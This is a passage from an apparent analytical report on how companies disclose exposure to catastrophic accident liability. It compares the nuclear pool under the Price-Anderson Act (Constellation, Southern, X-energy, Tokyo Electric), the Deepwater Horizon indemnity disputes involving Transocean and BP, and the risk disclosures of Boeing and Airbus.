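Constellation bases its $3.5 billion share on how much of each reactor it owns, since it owns some of them jointly with other companies. Its share is about 22 percent of the pool and equals the maximum payment for 21 reactors. At the yearly limit, it would take

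$$\frac{\$3{,}500 \text{ million}}{\$520 \text{ million a year}} \approx 6.7 \text{ years}$$

to pay, or six full payments and a smaller seventh one. Because of the delay, the bill costs less than $3.5 billion in today's money. If the first payment fell due after a year and investors discounted at 7 percent, it would be worth about $2.7 billion.

One year's payment would have taken 22 percent of Constellation's 2025 net income of $2,319 million, or 14 percent of its 2024 net income of $3,749 million. If Constellation could deduct the payment from its taxable income, the after-tax cost at its marginal rate of 25.6 percent would be about $387 million a year, or 17 percent of 2025 earnings. Shareholders would notice seven years of such payments, but they would be unlikely to bankrupt the company. In June 2025 outside investors held Constellation shares worth about $100 billion.

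Constellation can be charged for an accident at any US reactor in the pool, including one it has never owned or inspected. Its shareholders are therefore exposed to the safety of every other operator in the country, and they would still be exposed if they sold their shares and bought another nuclear company's.

Constellation discloses the cap and its own share for each incident, but a single disaster might count as several incidents. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a US accident involving three reactors, as at Fukushima, would be $47.8 billion, because owners would pay into the pool once for each reactor. Constellation's share would then be about $10.5 billion. If the yearly limit also applied once for each reactor, the company would pay up to $1.56 billion a year, or two-thirds of its 2025 earnings. An investor relying only on the note's figures could underestimate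 the worst case by a factor of three.

The note also warns that Congress could impose "revenue-raising measures" on the industry to pay claims above the cap, so Constellation does not promise that $3.5 billion is the most it could owe. In its risk factors, the company goes further, saying liability from a major incident at any US plant "could exceed our resources". An investor may struggle to reconcile that warning with a bill of $520 million a year. The cap makes ruin through public claims unlikely unless Congress changes the terms afterwards, but it does not protect against losses at Constellation's own plants.

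### Insuring the plant itself

Reactor owners insure their own property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that an owner might not be able to pay to clean up its site. The cleanup there cost about $1 billion, and the plant's owner had only $300 million of property insurance. The NRC requires $1.06 billion of cover per site, a figure it set in 1987 and has not raised since.

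Constellation buys $1.5 billion of coverage per site, more than it is required to. NEIL's policies cover damage to the plant, decontamination and the cost of closing it early. NEIL also sells insurance against long outages. If terrorist attacks damaged several insured plants within twelve months, Constellation could recover at most $3.2 billion in total, plus whatever NEIL collected from its own reinsurers and other sources.

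NEIL can also charge its members a retrospective premium if its losses are heavy. Constellation Energy's maximum is about $297 million a year, but NEIL has not charged one since it was founded in 1973. In recent years NEIL has paid money back to its members, including an estimated $114 million to Constellation for 2025. Constellation reports both amounts and says it can't predict future charges. If an accident destroyed a reactor, both pools could charge Constellation at once. The two yearly maximums total $817 million, or 35 percent of Constellation's 2025 earnings.

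Constellation says in the note that it is self-insured for property damage above $1.5 billion, but it gives no estimate of what a ruined site would cost it. The Japanese government expects dismantling the Fukushima plant to cost about ¥8 trillion, or $53 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. That figure covers several wrecked reactors and a huge quantity of contaminated water, so it is a poor guide to the cost of one damaged reactor. But even a tenth of it would be more than three times Constellation's cover.

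### A regulated utility and a reactor developer

Southern Company, which operates eight reactors in Georgia and Alabama, breaks down its obligation to the same pool in its annual reports. It gives the maximum per reactor, about $166 million in total and $25 million a year, and then the maximum for each of the two utilities that own the reactors. Alabama Power owns two, so its maximum is about $332 million. Readers can check these figures more easily than Constellation's single total.

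The companies also differ in who would finally pay. Southern warns that its utilities would bear any uninsured losses they could not recover from customers. State regulators set those utilities' prices and might let them pass on some of the cost. Constellation sells most of its power at market prices and usually has no such option. The same $166 million could therefore fall entirely on Constellation's shareholders but partly on Southern's customers, and investors can't tell this from the Price-Anderson figures alone.

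X-energy, which designs small reactors, raised $1 billion when it listed its shares in April 2026 (Beck, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Developer X-Energy Prices Upsized $1B IPO*). It hasn't delivered a reactor yet, and its customers will own and operate the plants. In its prospectus, X-energy warns that it has no insurance for the performance of its reactor, the Xe-100, and may be unable to get insurance at acceptable rates. The warning contains no dollar figures and does not mention the Price-Anderson Act, although the Act also protects designers and suppliers. X-energy also tells investors that an accident at any nuclear facility in the world could delay licensing or make its reactors more expensive.

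An investor would need to know that the Act keeps reactors below 100 megawatts outside the owners' pool. X-energy (2026) gives the Xe-100's output as 80 megawatts, with four or more reactors to a plant. Under current rules, owners of these smaller reactors buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of liability insurance, depending on the reactor's size and the local population, and the federal government pays any further claims up to a total of $560 million.

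That is the same $560 million that Congress chose in 1957. Adjusted for inflation, it would be more than $6 billion today. The low cap makes some sense for a small reactor, which contains less radioactive material, but a plant can have many of them. A separate rule in the law counts several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts at one plant as a single reactor in the pool. The operator of a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors could owe up to $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, while the operator of one with nine 80-megawatt reactors, which has the same total output, would owe nothing. The NRC has been studying whether to require more cover for the smaller reactors.

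The first Xe-100s are due to go to a Dow site on the US Gulf Coast. If Dow builds the plant, a statute will cap its liability for public claims from the reactors but not for claims from its chemical operations next door.

### Tokyo Electric and unlimited liability

Several international conventions resemble the American system. Rispoli (2026), in *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors*, explains that they make the operator alone liable, up to a cap, and provide public money for damage above it. Japan belonged to none of them in 2011, and its own law had no cap. An operator had to hold ¥120 billion of insurance or other security for each large site and was liable for everything above that. The law exempted operators from liability for exceptionally grave natural disasters and allowed the government to help an operator that could not pay.

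Before the accident, an investor in Tokyo Electric could not calculate the company's exposure to claims after an earthquake and tsunami, which could have been nothing, if the exception applied, or more than the company was worth. Tokyo Electric lists its shares in Tokyo and reports under Japanese rules, which also require a section on risks. Before 2011 it described natural disasters and equipment failures mainly as causes of power cuts, and the risks of nuclear power mainly as long shutdowns and the uncertain cost of handling spent fuel. Shutdowns were a reasonable concern, because an earthquake in 2007 had closed its largest nuclear plant and pushed the company into a loss. But an investor would not have learned from these passages that claims from the public could make the shares worthless.

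In 2008 Tokyo Electric's engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike Fukushima Daiichi, whose defences were designed for less than 6 metres. Managers asked an engineering society to study the question further and did not build a higher wall. The company gave the figure to its regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

The government decided that the exception for natural disasters did not apply. In its accounts for the year to March 2011, Tokyo Electric reported a loss of about ¥1.25 trillion and said there was serious doubt about whether it could stay in business. The loss did not include compensation for victims, which the company said it could not yet reasonably estimate. Its share price had fallen from about ¥2,100 to less than ¥200 by June.

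In December 2023 the government put the total cost of the accident at ¥23.4 trillion, or $156 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. This consisted of ¥9.2 trillion for compensation, ¥8 trillion for dismantling the plant and ¥6.2 trillion for decontaminating the area and storing the waste. A year before the accident, Tokyo Electric had net assets of about ¥2.5 trillion. The ¥120 billion of security covered a little over one percent of the compensation.

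Although its liability was unlimited, Tokyo Electric did not pay for everything itself. In 2011 parliament set up a public body to lend it the money for compensation, and ordered the country's other nuclear operators to contribute every year. The government took a controlling stake in Tokyo Electric in 2012 in return for ¥1 trillion. In effect, Japan created a shared pool after the accident, and shareholders in the other operators had to help pay for it. They could not have found the amount in any law from before 2011. Constellation's shareholders face the same kind of bill but can look up its size in advance.

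### The dispute over the cap

The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, argues that the Act gets money to victims quickly, lets a single federal court handle all the claims and costs taxpayers very little. Without the Act, victims might spend years proving who was at fault and then find that the company had no money left. After a severe release, reactor owners must give up most of their legal defences. According to EBSCO's summary, critics call the Act a subsidy that the industry could not exist without. They also say that it protects companies even when they were negligent, and that the fund is too small for a large accident.

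The damages from Fukushima support the complaint that the fund is too small. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that damages to the public passed $90 billion. The $16.3 billion cap for one reactor would cover 18 percent of that, and the $47.8 billion cap for three reactors 53 percent. In the three-reactor case, Congress would have to raise about $42 billion or leave those claims unpaid. If it charged reactor owners in proportion to their shares of the pool, Constellation would owe about $9.4 billion on top of its $10.5 billion share under the cap. Congress could also charge taxpayers or pay only part of the claims, so investors can rely on the cap only for accidents much smaller than Fukushima.

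Economists disagree widely about the value of the subsidy. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated from the premiums that insurers charged for the primary layer, and estimated it at about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2 million. A rough check gives a number in between. Accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima have occurred twice in about 20,000 years of reactor operation worldwide, or once in 10,000. If such an accident at one reactor cost the public $90 billion, about $74 billion would be above the cap, so the expected uncovered cost is

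$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \$74 \text{ billion} = \$7.4 \text{ million a year per reactor.}$$

For a large reactor, that is less than a dollar per megawatt-hour, perhaps 2 percent of the price of its electricity. The true figure is probably lower, because the accident frequency is based on only two accidents, one of which involved a Soviet design that nobody would license in the US. On these numbers, the subsidy is real but too small to explain nuclear plants' profits or losses. It may have mattered much more in 1957, when nobody could estimate the risk and companies would not build without a cap.

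In theory, the cap should make operators less careful, because a company that pays the same for a $20 billion accident as for a $200 billion one gains less by preventing the larger one. Sharing the bill across the industry weakens the incentive further. A company with one reactor could cause a $16 billion accident and owe the pool only $166 million, about one percent of the damage. Constellation would owe $3.5 billion whether the accident happened at its own plant or at a competitor's.

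Operators face other costs that give them reason to be careful. The owner of a ruined reactor loses an asset worth billions of dollars and has to pay for any cleanup beyond its insurance. Regulators might also shut its other plants. Since every owner pays for every accident, they all have a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspect and rate each plant. NEIL takes those ratings into account when it sets premiums, so the owner of a poorly rated plant pays more every year, even if the plant never has an accident.

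Japan's experience suggests that removing the cap would not be enough to make operators careful. Tokyo Electric had unlimited liability and a calculation showing that a tsunami could overwhelm its plant, yet it delayed acting. This is only one case, and weak regulation and the prospect of government help probably contributed. But unlimited liability adds nothing to a company's incentives once the damage is large enough to bankrupt it. Tokyo Electric's shareholders stood to lose about ¥3.4 trillion, the value of their shares just before the accident, whether the damage came to ¥5 trillion or ¥23 trillion.

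The cap makes a much bigger difference for Constellation. Without it, claims from an accident at one of its own plants could cost the company most of its 2025 market value of $100 billion, instead of $3.5 billion over seven years. If liability makes companies more careful, the cap should reduce care most at large, rich operators like Constellation, which could pay for much more of the damage than the law requires.

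## Stating who pays by contract and insurance, as offshore drillers do

Offshore drillers settle who would pay for an accident mostly through private contracts, whereas the Price-Anderson Act fixes in advance what each US reactor owner would pay. In its annual report for 2025, Transocean, the Swiss company that owned the Deepwater Horizon, tells investors that its customers would pay for oil pollution from a blowout, and states how much liability insurance it has. Those passages contain no estimate of what a blowout could cost. Investors therefore have to judge whether the customers would keep their promise, and whether the insurance would be enough if they didn't.

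### Who does what on an offshore well

An oil company leases an area of seabed, designs the well and owns the oil. Other oil companies often buy a share of the lease and pay the same share of the costs. The lead company hires a rig and crew from a drilling contractor such as Transocean for a daily fee, and hires service contractors for specialised jobs. At Macondo, BP led the project and held 65 percent of the lease, Anadarko 25 percent and a Mitsui subsidiary 10 percent. Transocean supplied the rig and Halliburton cemented the well.

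Contracts between oil companies and offshore drillers divide the losses from a blowout in advance, largely regardless of fault. This is meant to limit disputes over whose mistake caused it, which could last for years. Each side gives the other an indemnity, a promise to bear losses that would otherwise fall on the other. The driller usually bears injuries to its own crew and damage to its rig, even if the oil company was to blame. The oil company bears damage to the well and the reservoir. Who bears pollution losses depends on where the spill starts.

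This makes commercial sense for both sides. A driller earns its daily fee whether or not the well finds oil, while the oil company keeps the profit from a discovery and is usually much larger. In 2011 BP was worth $133 billion and Transocean $16 billion. A driller that had to cover the worst possible blowout itself would charge far more, and probably couldn't buy enough insurance.

Victims can still sue a driller that has an indemnity from the oil company. The indemnity only lets the driller recover the money from the oil company afterwards, if the oil company is able and willing to pay.

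### What Transocean tells investors about its contracts and insurance

Transocean describes the following division in its 2025 report:

| Loss | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| Pollution from oil and gas in the reservoir | Customer |
| Bringing the well back under control | Customer |
| Damage to the well or reservoir, and lost oil and gas | Customer |
| Pollution from the rig above the water, such as spilled diesel | Transocean |
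| Damage to the rig | Usually Transocean |
| Injuries to Transocean's crew | Usually Transocean |

Customers give the pollution indemnity under all of Transocean's current contracts, but the terms vary. In some, Transocean has agreed to limits on its protection and could have to pay certain damages up to a maximum dollar amount. The Deepwater Horizon contract had such a limit for a less dangerous situation. Transocean would pay up to $15 million per accident for damage to outsiders from pollution that the rig caused while away from the drilling site. Transocean doesn't say how many of its current contracts have limits or how high they are, so an investor can't tell whether they are closer to $15 million or $500 million.

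Transocean also warns that customers may be "unable or unwilling" to pay. Investors can at least check whether the main customers could pay, because Transocean names them. Six companies account for 85 percent of its contracted future revenue: Petrobras, Equinor, BP, Shell, Chevron and Woodside. Most of them could probably survive a bill of several billion dollars. The customers behind the other 15 percent may be much weaker, and a blowout could bankrupt a small oil company, leaving it unable to pay the driller.

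If a customer didn't pay, Transocean would turn to its insurance. It has $750 million of excess liability cover, which generally pays for injuries, damage to other people's property, pollution and wreck removal. Deductibles run up to $10 million for various claims. Transocean self-insures up to $75 million of this cover through a captive, an insurance company it owns, so outside insurers would pay at most $675 million. The policies have annual limits, so one accident could use up the cover for another that year.

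Transocean's rigs have separate insurance, but it generally excludes damage from named storms in the US Gulf, where eight of the 27 rigs are located. The company generally doesn't insure lost revenue, and it bears any liability above its policy limits.

Steamship Mutual's *Contractual Indemnity and Assured Issues After Deep Water Horizon* puts the comparable cover in 2010 at $50 million from a first insurer and $700 million from London insurers. Consumer prices have risen by about half since then, so the same amount would now pay for considerably less damage.

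Transocean gives these details in its business description and risk factors. Its audited note on contingencies covers asbestos lawsuits, an old waste site and service agreements, but not its exposure to a blowout. Unlike Constellation's share of the nuclear pool, Transocean's obligation would depend on the accident, the contract and probably a court's ruling.

### The federal cap on damages

Congress capped some of the cost of oil spills in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which it passed after the Exxon Valdez tanker ran aground in Alaska. The Act makes a "responsible party" pay for cleanup and damages even if it did nothing wrong. For an offshore well, the responsible party is normally the company that holds the lease. Damages include lost income and harm to property and natural resources.

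The cap on damages from an offshore well was $75 million in 2010. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2014), the federal agency that manages offshore leasing, raised it to $133.65 million from January 2015. Two increases later, the cap rose to $167.8 million from May 2023 (Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, 2023). These increases only kept up with inflation, so the cap was worth about as much in 2023 as in 1990. A larger increase would have needed a new law, according to the bureau's *BOEM Adjusts Limit of Liability for Oil Spills in Federal Waters* (2023). The agency must update the figure at least every three years, so the next adjustment was due in 2026.

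The responsible party must pay all cleanup costs, without limit. A cap would give a company a financial reason to stop cleaning once it reached the limit, even if oil was still spreading. The Act also allows claims under state law, and it doesn't cap penalties under the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution.

A company loses the cap on damages if the spill was caused by gross negligence (an extreme lack of care), willful misconduct, or a violation of a federal safety, construction or operating rule, including a violation by one of its contractors. Federal rules cover a well's casing, its cement and the testing of its blowout preventer, so investigators of a major blowout are likely to find a violation. A company therefore can't count on the cap in the accidents where it would save the most money.

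BP never used the cap. The Obama administration supported raising it retroactively, perhaps to as much as $10 billion, according to Anderson Kill's *Transocean Seeks To Cap Oil Spill Liability At $27M* (2010). In June 2010 BP agreed to put $20 billion into a claims fund, and in October it told the court that it waived the cap, while denying gross negligence. BP may not have given up much by doing so, given the exceptions to the cap and the political pressure.

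In September 2014 Judge Carl Barbier, who oversaw the federal litigation in New Orleans, found that BP's gross negligence and willful misconduct had caused the spill. vLex's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update* puts BP's share of the fault at 67 percent and Transocean's at 30 percent, which leaves 3 percent for Halliburton. Montgomery McCracken's *BP Found Grossly Negligent for Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2014) says he found Transocean and Halliburton negligent, a less serious finding than the one against BP.

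BP had already waived the cap, so the ruling mattered more for its penalties. Gross negligence raised the maximum Clean Water Act penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel. In January 2015 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) restated the finding and set the amount of oil that counted at 3.19 million barrels. The maximum was therefore

$$3.19 \text{ million} \times \$4{,}300 \approx \$13.7 \text{ billion,}$$

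instead of $3.5 billion. BP settled later that year, and its civil penalty under the Act came to $5.5 billion.

By July 2016 BP put the total cost of the accident at $61.6 billion, according to a letter to the SEC from the Institute for Policy Integrity (2016), a think tank at New York University's law school. That was about 820 times the 2010 cap of $75 million. An investor who had treated the cap as BP's maximum loss would have greatly underestimated what the company could lose.

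BP's insurance did little to offset the final cost of $61.6 billion. InsuranceNewsNet's *Transocean's Excess Insurers Ask Court to Clear Them of Obligation to BP* (2010) reports that BP's captive insurer would cover at most $700 million for one event and bought no reinsurance. The $700 million was about one percent of the cost, and it was BP's own money. BP's partners paid less than their shares. Anadarko, whose quarter share would have been about $15 billion, argued that it owed nothing because BP had been grossly negligent, and settled in 2011 for $4 billion.

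### How the Deepwater Horizon contract held up

Predecessors of BP and Transocean had signed the rig contract in 1998. Within weeks of the accident, Transocean also tried to limit its liability under a nineteenth-century shipping law. It asked a court to cap the claims against it at $26.8 million, the value of its remaining interest in the rig. Transocean's insurers had agreed to pay $560 million for the rig, which had sunk. The company expected to record an accounting gain of $270 million because the insurance exceeded the rig's book value. In 2014, Judge Barbier refused to let Transocean limit its liability under the shipping law.

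Transocean's main protection was BP's indemnity. Dittrick's *Transocean outlines indemnity language in Deepwater Horizon contract* describes the quarterly filing that disclosed it to investors in August 2010. Transocean already faced 206 claims. It believed BP owed it indemnity for "all liabilities for pollution or contamination" except pollution that started on or above the water. The filing quoted BP's promise to cover any "loss, expense, claim, fine, penalty, or liability". Transocean also filed the contract as an exhibit, so investors could read the whole promise, though they still had to guess which parts a court would enforce.

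BP accepted that it owed Transocean an indemnity for ordinary negligence, but argued that the clause didn't cover gross negligence, and that enforcing it in such a case would be against public policy. It also argued that Transocean had lost its protection by maintaining the rig poorly, training the crew badly and failing to monitor the well properly.

Judge Barbier answered most of these arguments in January 2012, in U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2012):

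- BP had to cover compensation that Transocean owed to outsiders for pollution from below the surface, even if Transocean had been grossly negligent.
- BP did not have to cover punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant.
- BP did not have to cover Transocean's civil penalties under the Clean Water Act.
- BP did not have to pay Transocean's defence costs until the court had decided the underlying claims, and never had to pay what Transocean spent on proving its right to the indemnity.

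The judge upheld the indemnity for gross negligence partly because the contract expressly extended it that far. He also distinguished an indemnity from a release, in which an injured party gives up its right to sue. An indemnity leaves victims free to claim compensation and only changes who finally pays. Penalties and punitive damages, by contrast, are meant to punish the company at fault and deter it from repeating the offence. If BP paid Transocean's penalty, Transocean would escape the punishment. Courts also base Clean Water Act penalties partly on the offender's conduct and finances, so a penalty set for Transocean might be inappropriate for BP.

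The judge's third reason was that both parties bore some of the risk. Transocean was responsible for the loss of its rig and the injuries to its crew, so the judge thought it still had reason to be careful. Transocean's insurance weakens this argument, because it covered the rig for more than its book value. But an accident would also make Transocean lose a long contract and much of its reputation, which insurance does not replace.

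The judge left open whether Transocean had broken the contract so badly that it lost the indemnity, though he doubted that it had. In 2014 he held that BP's promise was enforceable. For more than four years, Transocean's investors couldn't be certain that the company had its most valuable protection.

In 2013 Transocean agreed to pay the US government $1 billion in civil penalties and $400 million to resolve criminal charges. In 2015 it agreed to pay about $212 million to settle private claims, mainly for punitive damages. Most of this $1.6 billion was in categories that the 2012 ruling excluded.

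A rough estimate of what the indemnity saved Transocean is 30 percent of BP's $61.6 billion, or about $18 billion, which is more than Transocean was worth in 2011. This estimate is too high because BP's total includes its own penalties. An investor who took the August 2010 filing at face value would have missed more than a billion dollars in costs, but one who assumed the indemnity was worthless would have overestimated the costs by much more.

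The companies also fought over Transocean's insurance. The contract required Transocean to add BP to its policies, and BP tried to claim on them for the spill. The insurers sued in May 2010, arguing that the policies covered BP only for the liabilities Transocean had accepted, which excluded oil from the well. A federal appeals court ruled for BP and then withdrew its opinion. According to Baker Donelson's *BP Settlement Ends Texas Law Insurance Dispute*, the Texas Supreme Court decided in February 2015 that BP had no right to the money, and BP and Transocean dropped their claims against each other that May. If BP had won, it could have used up the insurance that Transocean's investors were counting on.

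### What changed in the filings

Transocean had warned investors about blowouts before April 2010. In its earlier annual reports, it explained that customers generally took on the risk of losing control of a well, including the resulting pollution, but might not have the money to pay. In its current report, it gives more attention to the risks that a customer will refuse to pay and that a court won't enforce the customer's promise to pay. It ran into both problems at Macondo.

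Transocean's new wording on indemnities still leaves out the most useful lesson, because it doesn't name civil penalties or punitive damages, which made up most of what the company paid after Macondo. Transocean gives criminal fines as its example of something the law won't let a customer cover, and says that enforcement of other indemnities "may be limited". The company also operates in nine countries, and courts in Brazil or Norway don't have to follow a New Orleans judge's ruling.

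The SEC pressed other companies for more detail as well. Its staff regularly review filings and send comment letters, which ask a company to explain a disclosure or improve it. The letters and replies normally become public after the review. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Improving Management of Deepwater Oil Drilling Risks* reports that the SEC sent dozens of these letters about offshore spills to oil and gas companies in 2010 and 2011. The staff asked for:

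- the effect of pending environmental legislation
- the possible liability for a blowout, including insurance limits and plans for dealing with a spill
- the amount of insurance for pollution
- any dollar limits on indemnities to business partners

The letters requested the facts investors need to work out who pays. But a comment letter applies only to the company that receives it. Transocean now discloses how much insurance it has and that its indemnities are limited, but not the amounts of those limits.

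Ceres, a group that campaigns for more environmental disclosure, reviewed the filings for 2010 of ten of the largest oil and gas companies. It rated none of them good on spill response and only four fair. Ceres had an interest in finding gaps, and some companies may not have had time to respond to the SEC. But four years later, the Institute for Policy Integrity and two partner organisations found much the same problem. They considered BP's filings the most complete of the handful they examined, and those of other companies too general. They wrote to the SEC, urging it to require estimates of the likelihood and total cost of a catastrophic blowout. The SEC didn't add such a requirement when it revised its disclosure rules in 2020.

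### A $10 billion blowout, with and without the indemnity

A catastrophic offshore spill could plausibly cost $10 billion. In 2012 the US Bureau of Ocean Energy Management put the social and environmental cost of such a spill off Alaska at about $10 billion for a low-volume spill in the Chukchi Sea and nearly $28 billion for a high-volume spill in the neighbouring Beaufort Sea.

Suppose a Transocean rig has a blowout on a customer's well in the US Gulf, with these costs:

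- $4 billion for controlling the well and cleaning up
- $4.5 billion for damages to outsiders and natural resources
- $1 billion in civil penalties, of which the customer owes $700 million and Transocean $300 million
- $400 million for the rig, which Transocean has fully insured
- $100 million for injuries to Transocean's crew

This example assumes that the penalties are uninsured, that one $10 million deductible applies, and that Transocean's captive insurer pays the first $75 million of any liability claim above the deductible. It also assumes that, if the indemnity fails, a court makes Transocean pay 30 percent of the pollution costs, its share of the fault at Macondo. Pollution costs here are cleanup, well control and damages, which total $8.5 billion.

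| Who pays ($ million) | Indemnity and cap both hold | Indemnity holds, cap does not | Neither holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 4,868 | 9,200 | 6,650 |
| Transocean's outside insurers | 415 | 415 | 1,075 |
| Transocean | 385 | 385 | 2,275 |
| Victims, or a federal spill fund | 4,332 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

As long as the indemnity holds, Transocean pays $385 million, made up of its penalty, the deductible and the captive's $75 million. It had $620 million of unrestricted cash at the end of 2025, so it could pay, though with little to spare. The cap doesn't change what Transocean pays in this case. It protects the customer and leaves the victims to bear most of the damages, unless they are compensated by the federal fund, which the oil industry largely finances through a tax.

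Without the indemnity, Transocean's share of the pollution costs is

$$0.30 \times \$8.5 \text{ billion} = \$2.55 \text{ billion.}$$

Adding the injuries would bring Transocean's liability claims to $2.65 billion, of which outside insurers would pay $675 million. With the penalty, the company would have to pay almost $2.3 billion itself, about six times as much as before. Its cash and its unused $510 million credit line would cover half of that, if the banks still let it borrow. It also had $5.66 billion of debt. Transocean might survive if it could spread the payments over several years. Its operations brought in $749 million of cash in 2025, but it would also need that money to pay its lenders.

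The result in this example depends heavily on the 30 percent share. Insurance would cover Transocean's part of the pollution costs, apart from the deductible and the captive's share, only if the court set that part below about 8 percent. If the customer went bankrupt, victims might be able to pursue Transocean for much more than its own share.

Even a valid indemnity could leave Transocean with a large bill. If the contract made Transocean responsible for the first $1 billion of pollution costs, its bill would rise from $385 million to $725 million, more than its unrestricted cash. Transocean's annual report includes the insurance, cash and debt figures for this calculation, but not the dollar limits in its contracts, so investors can't tell whether it has accepted such a term.

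## Stating how safe the operation is, as aircraft makers do

Investors can learn from Transocean's account of its insurance and indemnities who would probably pay for a blowout, but not how likely one is. For that they depend on what companies disclose about safety. Such disclosure is particularly difficult for aircraft makers, because airlines operate the product and one design fault can affect every aircraft of a model. In November 2025 Airbus told airlines to correct about 6,000 of its A320-family jets, more than half of those flying, because intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data. Most needed only a software change and were soon back in service. The fault in Boeing's 737 MAX took much longer to correct, and US regulators grounded the plane for 20 months.

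### Boeing's warnings before and after its accidents

In its report for 2017, the last before the first MAX crash, Boeing (2018) warned that its aircraft might "fail to satisfy performance and reliability requirements", which could raise costs or reduce revenue. That wording covers both a fatal crash and an engine that burns too much fuel. The risk factors didn't mention crashes or groundings, although regulators had grounded Boeing's 787 for three months in 2013 after battery failures. Boeing covered US safety regulation in one general sentence about complying with the rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

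After the second crash, Boeing treated the grounding as a separate risk. Its reports for 2019 and 2020 warned that regulators would decide when the MAX could fly again, and that delays could slow production and increase compensation to airlines. At the front of the 2020 report, Boeing promised never to forget the 346 victims and made a claim investors can't check, that safety is an "enduring, fundamental value".

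On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when the plane left Boeing's factory. Boeing filed its annual report less than four weeks after the accident. Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard* reproduces a Boeing warning from this period that the FAA was investigating Boeing's quality control, auditing the 737-9 production line and suppliers, and reassessing delegated authority, under which Boeing employees do some safety checks on the FAA's behalf. This warning was more useful than the 2017 wording because each FAA action could slow production and investors could follow the outcome.

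In its report for 2025, Boeing tells investors that it can raise 737 production only if the FAA agrees. It planned to reach 47 aircraft a month in 2026. Boeing also made smaller edits that reflect the accidents. In 2017 it said it faced government investigations because of its government contracts, heavy regulation and environmental cases, and in the 2025 version it added "accidents involving our products".

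| Boeing's report for | Product safety | Regulators | Grounding | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | "Performance and reliability" | General duty to follow FAA rules | Not in the risk factors | May be inadequate; no amount |
| 2019 and 2020 | Both crashes | Decide when the MAX can fly | A risk of its own | May be inadequate; no amount |
| 2023 | Quality problems in production | Investigation and audits under way | 737-9 grounding after the door plug | May be inadequate; no amount |
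| 2025 | Every aircraft must meet "exacting specifications" | Must agree to higher 737 output | Described as a past event | May be inadequate; no amount |

Boeing's insurance paragraph for 2025 is almost word for word the same as the one for 2017. It warns that Boeing's insurance may not be enough and that some liabilities "may not be insurable on commercially reasonable terms". Boeing has added spacecraft, weapons and other products to the list this applies to, but even after two crashes and a long grounding, it still does not disclose how much insurance it has.

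All the specific warnings came after the accidents they describe. An investor in early 2018 would have benefited from a plain statement that regulators might ground Boeing's best-selling model and stop its deliveries. Boeing could have made that statement without knowing about the fault in the MAX.

### Airbus

Airbus lists its shares in Europe and reports under Dutch and EU rules, so it doesn't file a Form 10-K. It published its latest risk factors in its board's annual report on 19 February 2026 (Airbus, 2026). Airbus' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) covers insurance in a section separate from the risk factors, whereas Boeing discusses its insurance only to warn that it might be inadequate.

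For many years Airbus warned of product-liability and warranty claims if a product failed to perform as designed, and said it believed its insurance was adequate but could not be sure. This is slightly more reassuring than Boeing's version but no easier to test. Around 2010, however, Airbus's parent company, then called EADS, also published its aviation liability insurance limit of €2.5 billion per accident and the same amount for all product-liability claims in a year.

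An investor could have divided that €2.5 billion by the 346 deaths in Boeing's two crashes to get about €7.2 million per death, which would probably cover most claims from two similar crashes. The disclosure is also evidence that an aircraft maker can state its limit without obvious harm to its business, although plaintiffs' lawyers presumably saw the figure too.

### Who is liable for a crash

The airline is usually the first to pay. For most international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 makes it liable for a passenger's death even if it did nothing wrong, up to a threshold of roughly $200,000 since December 2024. Above the threshold, the airline must pay proven damages unless it can show that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. Domestic flights come under national law. The Lion Air flight in October 2018 was domestic, so Indonesian rules set compensation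 at 1.25 billion rupiah per passenger, then about $82,000.

The treaty doesn't cover aircraft makers. Families can sue the maker directly, and an airline that has paid them can try to recover the money from the maker. In the US these cases mostly depend on state product-liability law, and no general cap limits an airliner maker's liability as the Price-Anderson Act limits a reactor owner's. A 1994 federal law blocks many lawsuits over small aircraft more than 18 years old, but it doesn't apply to airliners.

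As in the Bhopal case, damages depend heavily on where a case is tried, so aircraft makers often ask US judges to send cases abroad. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash and agreed that the families could have their compensation decided in Illinois. In return, the families gave up claims for punitive damages.

Boeing reports in the legal proceedings note of its 2025 accounts that fewer than five lawsuits by victims' families remain. It says it can't reasonably estimate any further loss "not covered by available insurance" from the remaining cases and investigations. The note doesn't include the total that Boeing and its insurers have already paid to families, because most of the settlements are confidential. Seven years after the first crash, investors therefore can't use the note to estimate what claims from another crash might cost.

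### Why a grounding can cost more than the deaths

Boeing agreed to pay $500 million to the families of MAX victims in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, and another $445 million in 2025. Together that is about $2.7 million per victim, on top of the private settlements. By comparison, in 2019 alone Boeing recorded $8.3 billion for compensating airlines that could not use their aircraft or had to wait for new ones. For payments to families to match that sum, the private settlements would have to average

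$$\frac{\$8.3 \text{ billion} - \$0.9 \text{ billion}}{346} \approx \$21 \text{ million per victim.}$$

This is possible but unlikely. In November 2025 a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of one Ethiopian Airlines passenger, but lawyers for some Lion Air families described settlements of just over $1 million each.

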